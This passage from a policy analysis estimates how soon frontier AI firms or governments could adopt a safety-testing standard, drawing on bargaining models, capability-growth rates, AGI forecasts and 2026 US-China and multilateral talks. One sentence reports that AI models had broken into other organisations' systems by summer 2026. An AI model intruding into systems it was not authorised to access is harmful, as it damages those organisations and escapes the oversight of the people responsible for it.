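The zeros mean only that none of the three scenarios fits into the time available. A severe enough emergency might lead to faster adoption. The other figures are no more precise than the assumptions behind them, so it is more useful to see how much the results change when only one assumption is changed.

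| Assumption changed | Leading firms, three years | Host states, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of agreement: 20 to 70% for firms, 3 to 25% for states | 18 to 51% | 12 to 56% |
| Working time: always slow to always fast | 16 to 49% | 24 to 40% |
| Chance that the effort survives: 50 to 90% | 24 to 42% | 23 to 41% |

For host states, the yearly chance of agreement matters most by a wide margin. For firms with three years, the speed of the work matters just as much as that chance. Firms with only one year cannot succeed unless the work goes fast. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can write and test the standard when the horizon is short, and mainly on whether governments want an agreement when it is long.

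The model's weakest assumption is that the yearly chance stays constant. Three years from December 2026 include less than one year of the next American presidency, while ten years include two presidential elections that could change the country's position. For host states, a more realistic yearly chance might be very low until 2029 and unpredictable after that.

### Why a longer future can delay agreement

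Governments' willingness to agree depends partly on how long they expect the agreement to last. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that a longer horizon makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a government that cheats has more years of cooperation to lose. But it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will apply for longer.

Suppose two governments both want a testing standard but disagree about who should run the tests. Each values its preferred version at 6 units a year and the other version at 4, and neither gets anything until they agree. If they expect the standard to be useful for *N* years, a government that gives in at once gets 4 × *N*. If it holds out for a year and the other side then gives in, it gets 6 × (*N* − 1).

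With two years, holding out brings 6 units and giving in brings 8, so the government gives in. With ten years, holding out brings 54 and giving in brings 40. The figures for holding out assume that the other side gives in, which it may not. If the government would accept the worse version after a failed year, holding out is worth trying with ten years of use when the chance of success is above 22 per cent. With four years, the chance would have to be above 67 per cent.

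Suppose two governments have agreed on the version that is less favourable to one of them, and that government could gain 12 units by secretly letting a company release an untested model. The other government would find out and end the cooperation. The government that cheated would then lose only 8 units if two years were left, which is less than it gained, but 40 units if ten years were left.

Fear of an accident weakens the incentive to hold out. If every year without a standard brings an expected loss of 10 units, the government with a ten-year future gains only 4 units by holding out successfully for a year. If its future were shorter than eight years, it should give in. Two governments that take the danger seriously should therefore agree sooner than two that see the standard mainly as a source of commercial advantage.

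With AI, waiting may also change which country is stronger. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The two countries cannot both gain on each other over the next two years, but if both expect to, both have a reason to wait.

If an agreement expires after two years, or the parties must revise it by then, they have less reason to fight over its terms. They are also more tempted to cheat near the end, unless both sides expect to renew it.

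### What deadlines do to negotiations

In the best-known experiments on deadlines, from 1988, the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues gave pairs of people several minutes to divide a prize. As usually reported, a large share of the pairs settled in the last seconds, and some ran out of time and got nothing. People seem to delay conceding because the other side might concede first.

Governments behave similarly, as the late rush to ratify the Montreal Protocol showed. So governments given three years to negotiate may well settle in the third, even if they could have settled in the first.

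In the experiments, both players lost the prize if they missed the deadline. The repeated extensions under the health regulations suggest that a deadline has much less effect when governments can extend it. But when a deadline is firm, negotiators who are short of time can agree on vague wording and leave the hard questions to someone else. For a testing standard, the hard question is usually what happens when a model fails the test.

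### How quickly a test goes out of date

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, were close to four months.

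If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times during an 18-month drafting process, growing by a factor of about 23. If drafters choose tasks that take a person one working day because those are at the limit of what models can do, that limit will have risen to more than four working weeks by the time they publish. Nearly every new model will then get the same result on their test.

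| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6-fold |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that length by spring 2026, so it is unclear whether the four-month pace has continued. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, because a model could become much better at office work without becoming much better at, say, designing a toxin.

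Halving the drafting time can more than double how long a test is useful. Assume that a test can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones until task length has grown 64-fold. At four months per doubling, this takes two years from the day the drafters choose the tasks. A test published 18 months after that day is useful for six months, while one published after nine months is useful for 15.

Rules on who runs the tests, how much access testers get to the model and who sees the results last longer than the tests, because they do not depend on how capable the model is. Drafters can put these rules in the main text and the tests in an annex that a technical group revises every few months. The ozone treaty's adjustments worked in a similar way. But whoever controls the annex decides how strict the standard is, so governments may argue as long about the group's membership as they would have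 about the tests.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

The time needed to put a frontier AI standard in place must be shorter than the time until the danger arrives, as in Mosca's inequality for encryption. Forecasts of when the danger will arrive vary by decades.

| Source, 2026 | What it forecasts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | AI that builds its successor without human involvement | About 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
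| Metaculus, a forecasting website (July) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (June) | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (June) | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |

Part of the spread comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much higher bar than automating AI research. Its dates are medians and assume such AI arrives before 2100. OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to present progress as fast, but the institute has found that recent AI test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

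A standard may also be needed before any of these dates, because AI models had already broken into other organisations' systems by the summer of 2026.

Someone who doesn't know which forecast to believe should consider how much a particular step would help under each one, rather than plan for the average. If 2029 and 2047 seem equally likely, a standard ready in 2038, the average, would be nine years late in one case and nine years early in the other.

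If the text is written and the laboratories are prepared before anyone agrees to adopt the standard, only the binding and checking stages remain after agreement. These take 4, 8 or 10 months for firms and 12, 24 or 36 months for host states. The same formula then gives these results.

| | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Leading firms, no preparation | 33% | 69% |
| Leading firms, prepared | 49% | 69% |
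| Host states, no preparation | 2% | 32% |
| Host states, prepared | 7% | 40% |

For firms, nearly all of the benefit of early preparation comes if the standard is needed soon. If there is a 30 per cent chance of that, early preparation would add about five percentage points to the chance of having a standard in time (30 per cent of 16 points). This may be worth paying for even if a late date is more likely, since the cost is mostly some experts' time and some laboratory equipment.

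A standard for all states has almost no chance of being ready in three years, but slower projects like this are still worth pursuing. If advanced AI arrives in the 2040s, there is time for one, provided governments start well before then.

### Talks between governments in late 2026

Whether 10 per cent a year is a fair estimate for the host states depends on politics, and the talks of late 2026 give mixed evidence.

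On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI, with 22 endorsements in total. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models pass certain levels of ability. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission, but not the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. The call is not binding and does not specify the levels of ability.

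Meanwhile, China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, with the next meeting due by November. It was unclear which incidents would count, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

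In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

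It is unclear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had happened.

The two presidents did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

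Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even for the incident channel, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. A testing standard would require much more of both governments. McGuire thinks that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. On this evidence, 10 per cent a year looks generous for the next two years.

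The dialogue does benefit from being part of trade negotiations that have a deadline. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and this gives both sides a reason to keep meeting. But the link to trade also means that a quarrel over tariffs or soybeans could stop the talks on AI.

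China is also building its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, whose leader also supported the Finnish and Norwegian call. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

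At least two of the 38 had completed their approval within about four and a half months. This is only 5 per cent, but the two include the sponsor, and it is too early to expect many more. The larger difficulty is that the organisation exists mainly to share technology and help poorer countries use AI. Its agreement includes safety as an aim, and the organisation could write testing standards later. If it did so without the United States, the world might end up with two standards.

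### Ways to save time

Drafting a standard before agreement saves the most time when the laboratories are ready too. In the estimate for leading firms, having both the text and the laboratories ready raises the chance of adoption within one year from 4 to 12 per cent. A finished text alone hardly changes that chance, because the firms would still have to wait for trained testers. Training testers might therefore speed up adoption more than refining the text.

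Early drafters also tend to be the people with the most at stake. If the leading companies write the standard before governments take an interest, they may choose tests that their own models pass, and governments in a hurry will find it hard to start again. Public funding for independent drafters would reduce this risk, though they would still need access to the companies' models to check the tests.

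Starting with few parties also helps. If each party has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing in a given year and decides independently, the chance that all agree is 51 per cent for three parties and 11 per cent for ten. In practice parties influence one another, which makes the difference smaller.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to join a week later. A small group can evidently grow quickly, at least when membership mainly benefits the members. A testing standard would also burden them, and a group without China would leave out some of the models that most need testing. Whether others join depends on how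 much trade or computing power the group controls, as with the tipping threshold for tankers.

Chip and cloud suppliers could provide that control without waiting for a treaty. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and a cloud company could refuse to run a model that has not passed the tests. According to TechRadar, the United States has added to its chip export controls by limiting how Chinese companies can rent advanced chips through data centres in other countries.

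This chokepoint will probably be strongest in the first few years. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own, and that its chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, the restrictions would still be effective over three years but perhaps much less so over ten. They also serve mainly to keep the United States ahead. If a Chinese developer cannot get the chips however safe its models are, it has no reason to take a safety test to obtain them. To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to offer them to companies that pass, which conflicts with that aim.

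Another problem with using cloud companies as gatekeepers is that Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models. A smaller developer might reasonably object to letting its competitors decide whether its model may run.

### The risks of haste

A rushed test may miss dangerous models, and how much this matters depends on the horizon. Suppose, using invented numbers, developers present one dangerous model for release every month. A rushed test takes six months to write and catches 40 per cent of these models, while a careful one takes 18 months and catches 80 per cent.

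| Dangerous models caught within | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed test only | 2.4 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Careful test only | 0 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| Rushed test, replaced by the careful one after 18 months | 4.8 after 18 months, 2.4 after one year | 9.6 | 19.2 |

The rushed test does better than the careful one over horizons of up to 30 months, but worse over longer ones. Starting with the rushed test and later replacing it with the careful one is best over two and three years, and no worse over one. This favours publishing a provisional test early, as ISO committees can do with a Technical Specification.

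The calculation assumes that a weak test is better than none, which isn't always true. A company might drop other precautions once its model has passed. If those precautions would have stopped 30 per cent of the dangerous models, the rushed test adds only 10 percentage points, and if they would have stopped half, the test makes things worse.

Provisional tests also tend to stay in use. Companies build their procedures around them, and a committee that has published something has less reason to hurry with the next version. An expiry date helps, and by Fearon's argument it should also make the first version easier to agree on, since neither side would be bound by it for long. But the replacement may be late, as most of the EU's AI standards were, so the rules have to cover that case. If the old test stays in force, developers who find it easy to pass gain from delaying the new one. If developers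 may not release new models until the replacement is ready, they have a strong reason to help finish it, but they are much less likely to agree to the standard in the first place.
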